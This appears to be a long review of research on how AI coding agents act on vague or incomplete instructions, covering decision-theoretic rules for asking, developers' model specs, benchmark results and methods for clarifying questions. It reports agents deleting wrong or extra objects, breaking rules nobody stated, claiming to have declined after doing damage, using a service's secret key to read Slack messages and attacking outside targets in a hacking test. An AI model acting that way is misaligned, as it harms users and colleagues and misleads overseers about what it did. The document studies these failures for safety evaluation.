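Moderate overconfidence does little harm when actions are reversible. If the agent reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, it will act on the user's machine when it should have asked, which wastes an average of half a minute per request. On the server, it will ask whether its confidence is 70% or 90%. Extreme overconfidence is the danger there. An agent that reports 99.99% but is right 99% of the time would delete branches from the server without asking, and each such request would take 49 minutes longer on average than if it had asked.

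Such high confidence is also very hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is wrong less than once in 5,000 decisions, a developer would need about 15,000 comparable decisions without a single error. Few developers will have that many for any one kind of deletion. So before an irreversible action, it is usually sensible to ask, however sure the agent is, or to find a way to make the action reversible.

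The agent's estimate of the loss can also be wrong. If it mistakes a colleague's branch for one of its own, it will estimate a loss of five minutes instead of 5,000, and at 90% confidence it will go ahead. Even a correct estimate helps only if it affects the decision, and experiments suggest that coding agents barely respond to how much damage an action could do. Horvitz defines the value of an action as its value to the user, which was reasonable for a program that opened windows on one person's screen. On a shared server, most of the loss falls on other people, so *b* has to include their losses too.

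How much a question disrupts the user depends on when it arrives. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent reading a message before they turned to their calendar. Longer messages took them more time, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. People often leave an agent to work by itself, and a question may then hold up the job until they return. If a question takes four minutes instead of one, asking is never the best choice on the user's machine. On the server, asking is best only when the probability is between 0.8 and 0.9992, and below 0.8 the agent should do nothing.

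Finally, the calculation assumes that the user answers correctly. Li and colleagues tested the favourable case on 540 tasks that called for a question or a changed requirement, giving the model reliable feedback after each valid response. GPT-6-Astra completed 99.07% of them. Real users are less reliable. They may not know which branches their colleagues still need, or they may approve without reading. Suppose the agent is 90% sure about a deletion on the server, and the user always approves the deletions they want but also approves one in every hundred that they don't. Asking is then worth

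0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 5,000 − 1 = −1.5 minutes,

which is worse than doing nothing. The user would have to catch more than 99.3% of the unwanted deletions for the question to be worthwhile.

### Developers' written rules

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and use judgement where their instructions do not cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers using earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what the user wants. In Horvitz's terms, such evidence can raise *p* without the assistant having to ask the user a question.

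In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the new version's guidance on unclear requests. Under this guidance, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a question is ambiguous, it should cover every possible meaning where it can. It should check with users who might not stand by their request after thinking it over, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed.

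Covering every meaning works well for answers, where it only adds a paragraph to read. It would be a dangerous way to delete branches, because the agent would remove everything that any reading allows. Li and colleagues' approach is safer for destructive actions because it permits only what is acceptable under every reading.

The Spec also departs from Horvitz, whose rule lets an assistant act on a guess whenever it is probable enough. In an example from the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. An agent that applied this to an unclear request could not treat its confidence about what the user wants as consent to act.

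Two of the Spec's rules concern side effects. Under the first, the model should control them and tell the user about them. OpenAI has moved this rule to a level where users can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays the view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A user can reasonably waive protection for their own files, but that doesn't reduce the loss to a colleague whose branch disappears. Under the second rule, which is at the top level, the model should treat side effects as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This addresses one of the errors in Anthropic's incident log, where an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy.

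Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code that focuses on keeping humans in control of very advanced AI. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the company intends the code to guide the models it develops from 2027 onwards.

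All these documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's tests from before the October revision, compliance with the Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover everything in the Spec, including personality and tone, so these percentages do not measure how often a model mishandles an unclear request.

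## What agents do when details are missing

Under Horvitz's rule, an assistant should be slower to act when it is less sure what the user wants, and slower still when a mistake would do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on both points with UnderSpecBench, their benchmark from *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. Vague instructions made the agents somewhat slower to act, but the possible damage made almost no difference.

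### A test that changes only the wording

The benchmark's 69 tasks are routine software and server maintenance, such as deleting a temporary tag, clearing a build cache, rolling back a release or silencing a known alert. For each task, Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand, then produced 31 other versions by swapping phrases in and out.

| What varies | Levels | At one end | At the other end |
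|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: what the user wants done | 4 | The instruction states the action in full | The instruction drops the context and hints that the system is live |
| Target: which object to change | 4 | The instruction gives a full, unique name | The instruction uses a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects |
| Blast radius: how far a mistake would spread | 2 | The action affects a contained development system | The action affects a shared or production system, where a mistake reaches other people and nobody can undo it |

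That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts. The files, tools and correct action are the same in all 32 versions, so any consistent change in an agent's behaviour must come from the wording.

The agents worked in sealed containers and could run commands without anyone's approval. They used real copies of Git and other lightweight programs, and imitations of server tools too heavy for a container. The imitations reproduced the original tools' commands, error messages and effects. After each run, a program identified what the agent had changed by comparing the project with its earlier state and checking the command log. A language model was used only when the agent had taken no action, to classify its last message as a question, a refusal or some other kind of stop. A person checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85.

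### One task, clear and vague

One task is to delete stale branches. The two example instructions below follow the benchmark's definitions but are not its actual prompts.

- Clearest: "Delete the branch alex/old-login from the development repository. Its work is already merged."
- Vaguest: "The release goes out tonight and this is a mess. Deal with the old one."

Suppose the project also contains the branches sam/old-login, old-checkout and old-search. An agent given the clear instruction can still finish the job with one ordinary delete command. In the vague instruction, "deal with" might mean archive and "the old one" fits four branches, but the scoring program still accepts only Alex's branch as the right answer.

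| What the agent does | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|
| Deletes Alex's branch with the ordinary command | Safe success |
| Deletes Sam's branch | Wrong target |
| Deletes Alex's branch with a forced command it did not need | Too broad or destructive |
| Deletes every branch with "old" in its name | Wrong target, and too broad |
| Asks which branch the user means | No action, with a question |

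The vague instruction doesn't identify Alex's branch, so an agent can only delete the right one by luck. The sensible response is to ask the user which branch to delete.

### Vague targets did the most harm

The agents usually acted even when details were missing. They acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction named the target exactly, and in 59.5% when it described the target most vaguely. The next table covers only the runs in which an agent acted. It pools all the agents, and each column averages over every level of the other two factors.

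| Share of runs with an action | Target named exactly | Target vaguest | Intent clearest | Intent vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 67.9% | 8.6% | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% | 31.9% | 50.4% |
| Too broad or destructive | 31.4% | 87.0% | 47.3% | 66.3% |

The last two rows overlap because one command can both affect the wrong object and go too far. Given how often the agents acted, these figures mean that the share of all runs ending in an overstep rose from about 23% to 54% as the target became vaguer.

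The 75.1% figure depends on how many similar objects the researchers put into each project, since an agent picking at random among four would choose a wrong one 75% of the time. It does not predict how often agents delete the wrong thing in an office. The 59.5% figure is more informative because it measures how often agents acted when they had no way of knowing which object the user meant.

Vague intent did less harm. If the instruction names one branch and calls it stale, an agent can usually infer that the user wants it deleted. But even when the instruction named the exact target, nearly a third of actions were broader or more destructive than the task needed.

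Agents asked questions more often each time the target became vaguer. When the intent became vaguer instead, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5 asked more often at first but less often at the vaguest level, in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and then 49.6% of runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. With a very vague intent, it has nothing so definite to ask about.

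### The agents compared

The study covered five combinations of harness and model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and DeepSeek-v4 comes from a Chinese company. OpenCode is an open harness that runs models from different developers. The first three columns of figures are shares of all runs.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Question | Oversteps as a share of runs with an action |
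|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |

Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those figures are from the last column, which excludes every run where the agent asked or stopped.

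DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked. A test that counted only finished tasks would have ranked it first.

### The possible damage barely mattered

The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. The largest drop for any one agent was five percentage points, and Codex with its own small model acted slightly more often when the stakes were higher. The agents were also no more careful when they acted on shared or live systems, where 43.0% of their actions were safe successes, compared with 42.4% on contained ones.

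The design may slightly understate the agents' caution. Only the wording changed, so an agent that looked around would have found the same project under either description. Blast radius also had only two levels, compared with four for intent and target. Still, the result barely changed between the two descriptions for any of the five agents, even though the words "production system" are a clear warning.

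### Single objects and shared systems

The kind of system mattered far more than how the instruction described it. On seven of the benchmark's nine kinds of task, the right action changes one object, such as an issue, a branch or a build file. Of these seven, agents went too far in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and in 37.6% on changing a project's list of external dependencies, which had the highest rate. The other two kinds had higher rates still, at 59.8% for deployment and traffic routing and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring.

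An agent may identify the right target and still change more than the user wanted because, according to Ji and colleagues, some jobs can only be done through a mechanism that many things share. A command to delete a branch affects only the branch it names. But to take down one preview page, the agent has to edit the table of rules that directs every visitor to the site, and a rule that matches slightly too much will also cut off other pages. Alerts, quotas and log storage can work the same way, with one setting covering many services.

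Agents also acted more often on infrastructure tasks. They acted in almost 90% of those runs (12.6% were safe successes and 77.2% were actions that went too far), compared with about 65% of runs across the whole benchmark.

This evidence is weaker than that on wording because it compares different tasks. Server tasks may be harder for other reasons, and they probably relied more on simulated tools. The infrastructure figure is the least reliable, since the paper lists seven such tasks in one place and mentions three in another. Still, an agent working on a shared mechanism can damage more, however good its guess is.

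### Telling when to hold back

Every task in UnderSpecBench has one right action. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell a request they should carry out from a nearly identical one they should not. The two tasks in each of its 263 pairs differ in one detail of the instruction, the tools or the surroundings, and that detail makes it wrong to go ahead with the altered version. For that version, the agent has to refuse or ask a question, and stopping without explanation doesn't count.

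An agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

In 166 of the pairs, the problem is there from the start. The request may lack a detail, allow several actions, contradict itself, involve unusually high stakes or need a tool the agent doesn't have. In the other 97, the agent runs into the problem while working. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on a file that should be the approved 2024 version of a policy. The file's own data gives the year as 2024, but in the altered task the official register lists 2025.

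Liu and colleagues tested 17 models in four harnesses. On average, the models responded correctly to 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should not have. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 got the most pairs right, at 59.5% and 59.4%, though they had different weaknesses. GPT-4o got the fewest, at 33.0%.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back |
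|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |

Opus 4.7 was the only model of the 17 that was better at holding back than at acting.

Models got 61% of pairs right when tools were missing or broken, compared with 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting. This difference is not surprising, because a broken tool usually returns an error and a gap in an instruction does not.

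The agents often had the evidence they needed. Of the failures where the problem came up during the work, 74% happened after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Across all the tasks that called for holding back, the agent went ahead without objection in 19.7% of runs. In another 2.6%, it did the damage and then told the user it had declined.

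As in UnderSpecBench, agents in this test were no more cautious where caution mattered most. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. This test provides stronger evidence because it included large models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. However, each model attempted each task only once, and software generated the tasks and the simulated services. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94% to be well designed.

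### Rules the user forgot to mention

A missing rule, unlike a missing target, leaves no visible gap. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *AM-Bench* by taking 48 tasks that agents could mostly do and removing or blurring one kind of information at a time. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Information removed | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Did both |
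|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The rules on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when they lacked the goal or the context. When they lacked the rules, they finished tasks as often as before but broke at least one rule each time.

The 4.7% is a harsh measure, because the agents never saw the rules and the test environments included tempting tools they were not supposed to use. In a fairer version of the test, where the rules were present but unclear, agents followed them in 46.6% of runs and finished 72.3% of the tasks. Still, the harsh version matches a common situation. A user who forgets to mention that a folder is off limits will get finished work with nothing in it to show that the agent went into that folder.

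### Why agents guess

The best-tested explanation is that agents settle for a plausible object nearby. Ji and colleagues changed only the description of the target, and agents acted on the wrong target more often with each change, so the missing name must be a cause. In the logs, agents picked a likely candidate from the files around them and acted on it without confirming the choice. The experiment doesn't explain why agents settle for a likely candidate.

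One reason may be that agents don't gather enough information. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, counts how often they skip or misread files they need before acting. Depending on the agent, this happened in 22% to 33% of code-writing cases, up to 67.5% of file-management cases and up to 98.5% of tasks involving the wider system. More reading would not fully solve the problem, because most of the agents that failed partway through a task in Liu and colleagues' test had seen the warning and carried on.

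A second possible explanation is that developers reward models for finishing tasks, so the models may learn to act rather than stop. Ji and colleagues propose this, but they trained no models, so it remains a conjecture. The circumstantial evidence is reasonable. In Liu and colleagues' results, a model that carried out a task correctly was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered version of that task. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. Greater skill therefore does not automatically bring restraint. But companies change many things between versions, and outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

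*CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method that teaches agents when to ask instead of guessing. The trained agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set, and it correctly judged whether a question was needed for 84% of all the instructions, vague and clear. This makes it more plausible that ordinary training created the habit of guessing, but doesn't prove it.

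OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September, uses the written reasoning of OpenAI's coding agents to explain their misbehaviour. It says misbehaviour in coding generally comes from overeagerness to finish and from reading instructions too permissively, with the model assuming it may do anything the user has not clearly forbidden. That would explain why agents kept working when Huang and colleagues took the rules away. However, the report describes the reasoning that comes before the mistake and doesn't show what in the training produced it.

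The last explanation is that some harnesses make it hard to ask. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Huang and colleagues also found that agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. So the harness clearly affects how often an agent asks. Ji and colleagues suspect that the decisive feature is a dedicated tool for asking the user questions. They rightly call this a conjecture, because testing it would mean running one harness with and without such a tool.

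Their figures also suggest that asking more questions would not be enough to keep agents from overstepping. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's harness as in OpenCode, yet it overstepped in about the same share of runs (32.6% and 32.2%). Its rate of safe success was lower in OpenAI's harness, at 15.5% compared with 25.3%, and it made fewer plans and trial runs there. The extra questions seem to have replaced actions that would have been fine. The harness also does not explain every difference between models. Liu and colleagues found that closed models held back correctly on 62.4% of the tasks that called for it, compared with 53.1% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Moving four models to another harness did not remove that gap.

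A team of cooperating agents may do better. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that one such team, built from existing models, asked few questions on simple coding tasks and more on complex ones. This suggests that the models can already recognise many missing details, but that the usual harness makes poor use of that ability.

### The strongest models of late 2026

UnderSpecBench used small or cheap models, so its rates may not apply to the best ones. But stronger models do not always do better with incomplete instructions. Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's leading model until September 2026. It was among the top two when the instructions were complete, but came fourth when information was missing or ambiguous. In that case it finished the work within the rules in 17.0% of runs, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek's lighter model, which came first.

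GPT-6 Astra caused much less unintended harm than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI tested both in realistic office software for email, sales, project management and web browsing. The tasks combined ambiguous instructions with similar-looking items and complicated permissions, and each had a safe solution. Sol caused some unintended harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. The rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. A written policy on when to get the user's approval reduced Sol's overall rate of harm to 8.0% but Astra's only to 3.0%, so Astra had already learned most of the caution that the policy supplied.

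Anthropic's models have improved too. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares models from both companies on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke mistakes. All the models ran in the same basic harness without extra safeguards.

| Model | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |

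OpenAI says that Astra uses context to fill in routine details and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor points but waits for an answer on consequential ones. This is close to Horvitz's rule. The low rate of harm fits OpenAI's description, as does Li and colleagues' finding that Astra mostly erred by hesitating needlessly.

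OpenAI's tests do not vary the wording while holding everything else fixed, so they cannot show whether Astra responds to a missing target or to the size of the possible damage. A UK AI Security Institute test included in OpenAI's safety report comes closer to isolating the effect of a missing rule. The institute gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, which may have made it bolder. Even so, the comparison suggests that leaving out a rule can greatly change the behavior of a model that mostly obeys the rules it is given.

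On ordinary work, serious oversteps are now rare. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Sol and Astra and counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Sol took 73 such actions and Astra took 34. At that rate, a company that gave Astra 1,600 such tasks a day would see about one serious overstep daily. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from the running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages.

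## Clarifying questions: when agents ask and how much it helps

A clarifying question helps only if the agent notices that the instruction leaves something out (such as which branch the user means), asks about the right detail and uses the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these steps separately on software tasks. Its results and those of several later experiments suggest that agents are worst at noticing that something is missing. When agents ask, their questions are usually sensible, but they often carry on without asking.

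### How much questions can recover

In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues measured how much asking the user helps. They had a language model remove one or two details from tasks that agents could mostly do. Agents then attempted the shortened tasks with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model, which knew the original task, played the user. It answered questions about the missing details and told the agent to use its own judgement on anything else.

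The 285 shortened tasks came from three benchmarks. The table covers the 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents choose and use software tools. The scores are pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, questions allowed | Trials with a question | Points gained per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
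| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 15 |

The fall from 100% to 47% is not an estimate of how much vague requests lower success rates in everyday use. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three reference models, including Opus 4.5, could complete, which is why the first column is so high. They also chose half of the shortened tasks because agents had failed every attempt without the missing detail.

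Most of the benefit came from tasks that the agent could not do without the answer. On those 50 tasks, asking questions raised Opus 4.5's score from 14% to 70%. On 30 tasks where agents had sometimes succeeded without asking, its score rose only from 73% to 77%. On the other 20, where agents could reliably infer the missing detail, it rose from 90% to 100%. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on that last group when it could ask, though the difference was only two tasks.

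How much questions helped also depended on what kind of detail was missing. Asking questions raised Opus 4.5's score by more than 40 points when the instruction lacked a limit or a data source, and by 31 points when it lacked part of the goal. Missing background knowledge hardly mattered on this benchmark. Opus 4.5 completed 92% of such tasks without asking, and asking did not raise its score.

Asking questions often helped on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials there, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All five models gained four to seven points on the other 85 tasks, which came from a simulated software company.

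Vague wording could be worse than an obvious gap. Pu and colleagues compared task instructions that had details removed with versions that replaced those details with vague phrases. For example, one task told the agent to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue and gave the exact colour code. One version left out the colour, and another asked for "a specific shade of blue". Across 233 sets of removed details, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of tasks when the details were missing and 19.2% when vague phrases replaced them. The suggested explanation is that a vague phrase gives the agent enough to make a confident guess, while a gap is easier to notice. The test covered only one model, but the result fits Ji and colleagues' finding that agents readily settle on a plausible object when the user says "the old one".

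### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* took 500 real reports of software problems and had GPT-4o summarise each one too vaguely for an agent to solve. Each agent received either the original or the summary, along with a mild or strong invitation to ask questions. The mild one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one said that success depended on having every relevant detail. The table gives results for four of the six models.

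| Model | Vague reports with no question: mild invitation | Strong invitation | Complete reports with a needless question: mild invitation | Strong invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without an invitation to ask questions, the models almost never asked any, even though the summaries were obviously incomplete. After the stronger invitation, only Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds, asking when it didn't need to and failing to ask when it did. Llama 3.1 started asking about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

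These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested 11 models on DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several searches to answer. Every question contains one to three ambiguous points. To illustrate, a user might ask where the composer of "the film of the novel" was born when the novel has three film versions. An agent that picks the wrong film will research the wrong composer.

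Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of these questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8%. When Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguity, Gemini's score rose to 81.0%. They also compared what nine of the models did at the same 146 ambiguous points:

- Agents that searched and then asked the user got past the point 93.4% of the time.
- Agents that guessed without much searching got past it 56.5% of the time.
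- Agents that searched heavily and then guessed got past it 51.9% of the time.

Tao and colleagues suggest that the agents that searched heavily had often noticed several candidates but kept looking for evidence that only the user could supply. Asking helped partly because the designers made sure that one clue from the user would settle each ambiguity. The agents also chose when to ask, so the groups may differ in other ways. Still, all nine models did best when they searched and then asked.

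Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max shows that noticing ambiguity and asking good questions are separate skills. It asked only seven questions per 100 tasks, but the evaluation judged nearly 95% of them good. A reminder that requests might be ambiguous helped most models, raising average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7% across the ten with complete results. It didn't help Opus 4.7, which asked almost twice as often with the reminder but scored slightly lower.

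The models were better at spotting a false statement in the request than at noticing that a description matched more than one thing. A false statement conflicts with what the agent finds, but when several films match a description, each one looks like a good answer.

Results on programming tasks are similar. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 419 vague programming requests, each with a prepared list of questions a programmer should ask. GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the listed questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one. Neither this study nor Tao and colleagues' included the more cautious GPT-6 Astra.

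### Choosing the question

One instruction in the benchmark *ClarEval* (2026) was to "organize" a list of items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and their ID numbers, and took three turns to get to the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the items by ID in ascending order.

Agents often need to explore their environment before they can ask good questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked only about what they could not find. Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions and Qwen 3 Coder 6.0, yet they obtained almost the same amount of information by the study's measure.

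The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions that a simulated user could answer from the original report with ones it could not. The answerable questions tended to be about things the user had seen, such as the web address in an error message, while the unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal state, such as which part of its error handling had failed.

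The same study estimated which missing details mattered most by removing different ones and recording whether the agent still fixed the problem. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure were most strongly associated with success, although the estimates overlapped too much for a firm ranking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model to ask about important details that users were likely to know. Agents fixed roughly 37% of problems whether they used its questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

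Agents also tend to pack several questions into one. This was the most common fault a language model found when Pu and colleagues had it review agents' questions. Among trials in which the agent asked questions, the reviewing model flagged 38% of GPT-5.2's for asking too much and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's for asking too little.

### Using the answer

To test how well agents used the answers they got, *Ambig-SWE* required them to ask questions. The agent was told that the user had useful hidden details and was allowed up to three exchanges. It solved up to 74% more problems than the same model did when working from the same vague summaries without asking questions. This is a relative gain, so an agent that solved 20 problems out of 100 without asking would solve about 35.

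Even with answers, every model did worse than it did with the complete reports. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on those reports, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. Sonnet 4 also took more steps with questions, averaging 75 compared with 65 without them.

Some of the shortfall came from agents that asked for information and then made little use of it. Qwen 3 Coder would ask which files needed changing, receive the answer, and search the code for the same files anyway. It solved 52% of problems when it got file locations and 55% when it didn't. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% with them and 38% without. These comparisons are only suggestive, because each model chose when to ask for file locations.

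### Methods for deciding when to ask

Telling an agent to ask more often doesn't reliably make it ask at the right times. *Ask or Assume?* instead adds a second agent that reviews each action the coding agent proposes and requests clarification if the user's intention is unclear. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of a set of vague software problems, while a single agent solved 61.2%.

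Fang and colleagues tried the same idea on their programming requests and found a smaller benefit. They also developed a method, CONTRA, that checks whether the answer to a question would change the finished program:

1. A language model lists possible questions about the request, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that do not concern what the program should do, and questions that the request already answers.
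3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that follow one answer and three that follow the other.
4. It runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them. For each answer, an output counts only if at least two of the three programs agree on it, so that one faulty program cannot decide the result.
5. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
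6. It asks the user one of the remaining questions, then uses the reply to decide whether to ask another. It stops after five at most.

Suppose a user asks for a program that removes repeated numbers from a list. One possible question is whether to keep the first or the last copy of a repeated number. With the list 3, 1, 3, keeping the first copy gives 3, 1 and keeping the last gives 1, 3, so the question is worth asking. Another possible question is whether, given an empty list, the program should return the original list or a new empty one. The method drops this question because the output is empty either way.

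The next table averages results over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ClarifyGPT is an older method that writes several programs from the same request and asks a question when their outputs differ. It asks many needless questions because ordinary mistakes in the programs can also make the outputs differ.

| Method | Share of the listed questions it asked | Share of its questions that were on the list |
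|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 19.3% | 41.6% |
| Second agent | 23.6% | 33.0% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| CONTRA | 38.0% | 45.4% |

CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed more than 60% of the listed questions. It also needs six trial programs for every question it tests this way. That is practical for a small program in an isolated environment, but an agent cleaning up branches would have to test each interpretation of the instruction on a copy of the project, and the copy would not show which branches colleagues still need.

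Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. After each tool call, the small model reads the conversation and the result, then either asks the customer a question or lets the agent continue. Its training rewards questions whose answers make the customer's true goal easier to predict:

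*R* = [log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | conversation)] / *L*

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to a written description of the goal, and *L* is the length of that description in tokens. Dividing by *L* stops long descriptions from counting more than short ones. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a blue kettle for a red one but has only said that something is wrong with an order. Before the question, the model gives each token of the description a probability of 0.20 on average. After the customer answers a question about which item to change and how, the average rises to 0.25. The reward is log(0.25/0.20), or about 0.22.

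The model gets a reward of zero for not asking a question. A question that only adds distracting text can lower the probability and make the reward negative, which discourages such questions. Deng and colleagues also made the simulated customer reveal details only in response to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise the model could have gained rewards by asking for "more information" every time.

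Across five different agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps in total. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions and lowered success slightly. Better questions could not have added much more for at least one of the agents, which succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and 18.0% with the customer's full instructions from the start. The test covered only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

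The choice of reward seems to matter, since a question can be well written without getting the agent the information it needs. When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded questions that another language model rated highly, the same agent's success on airline tasks fell from 14.3% to 8.0%.

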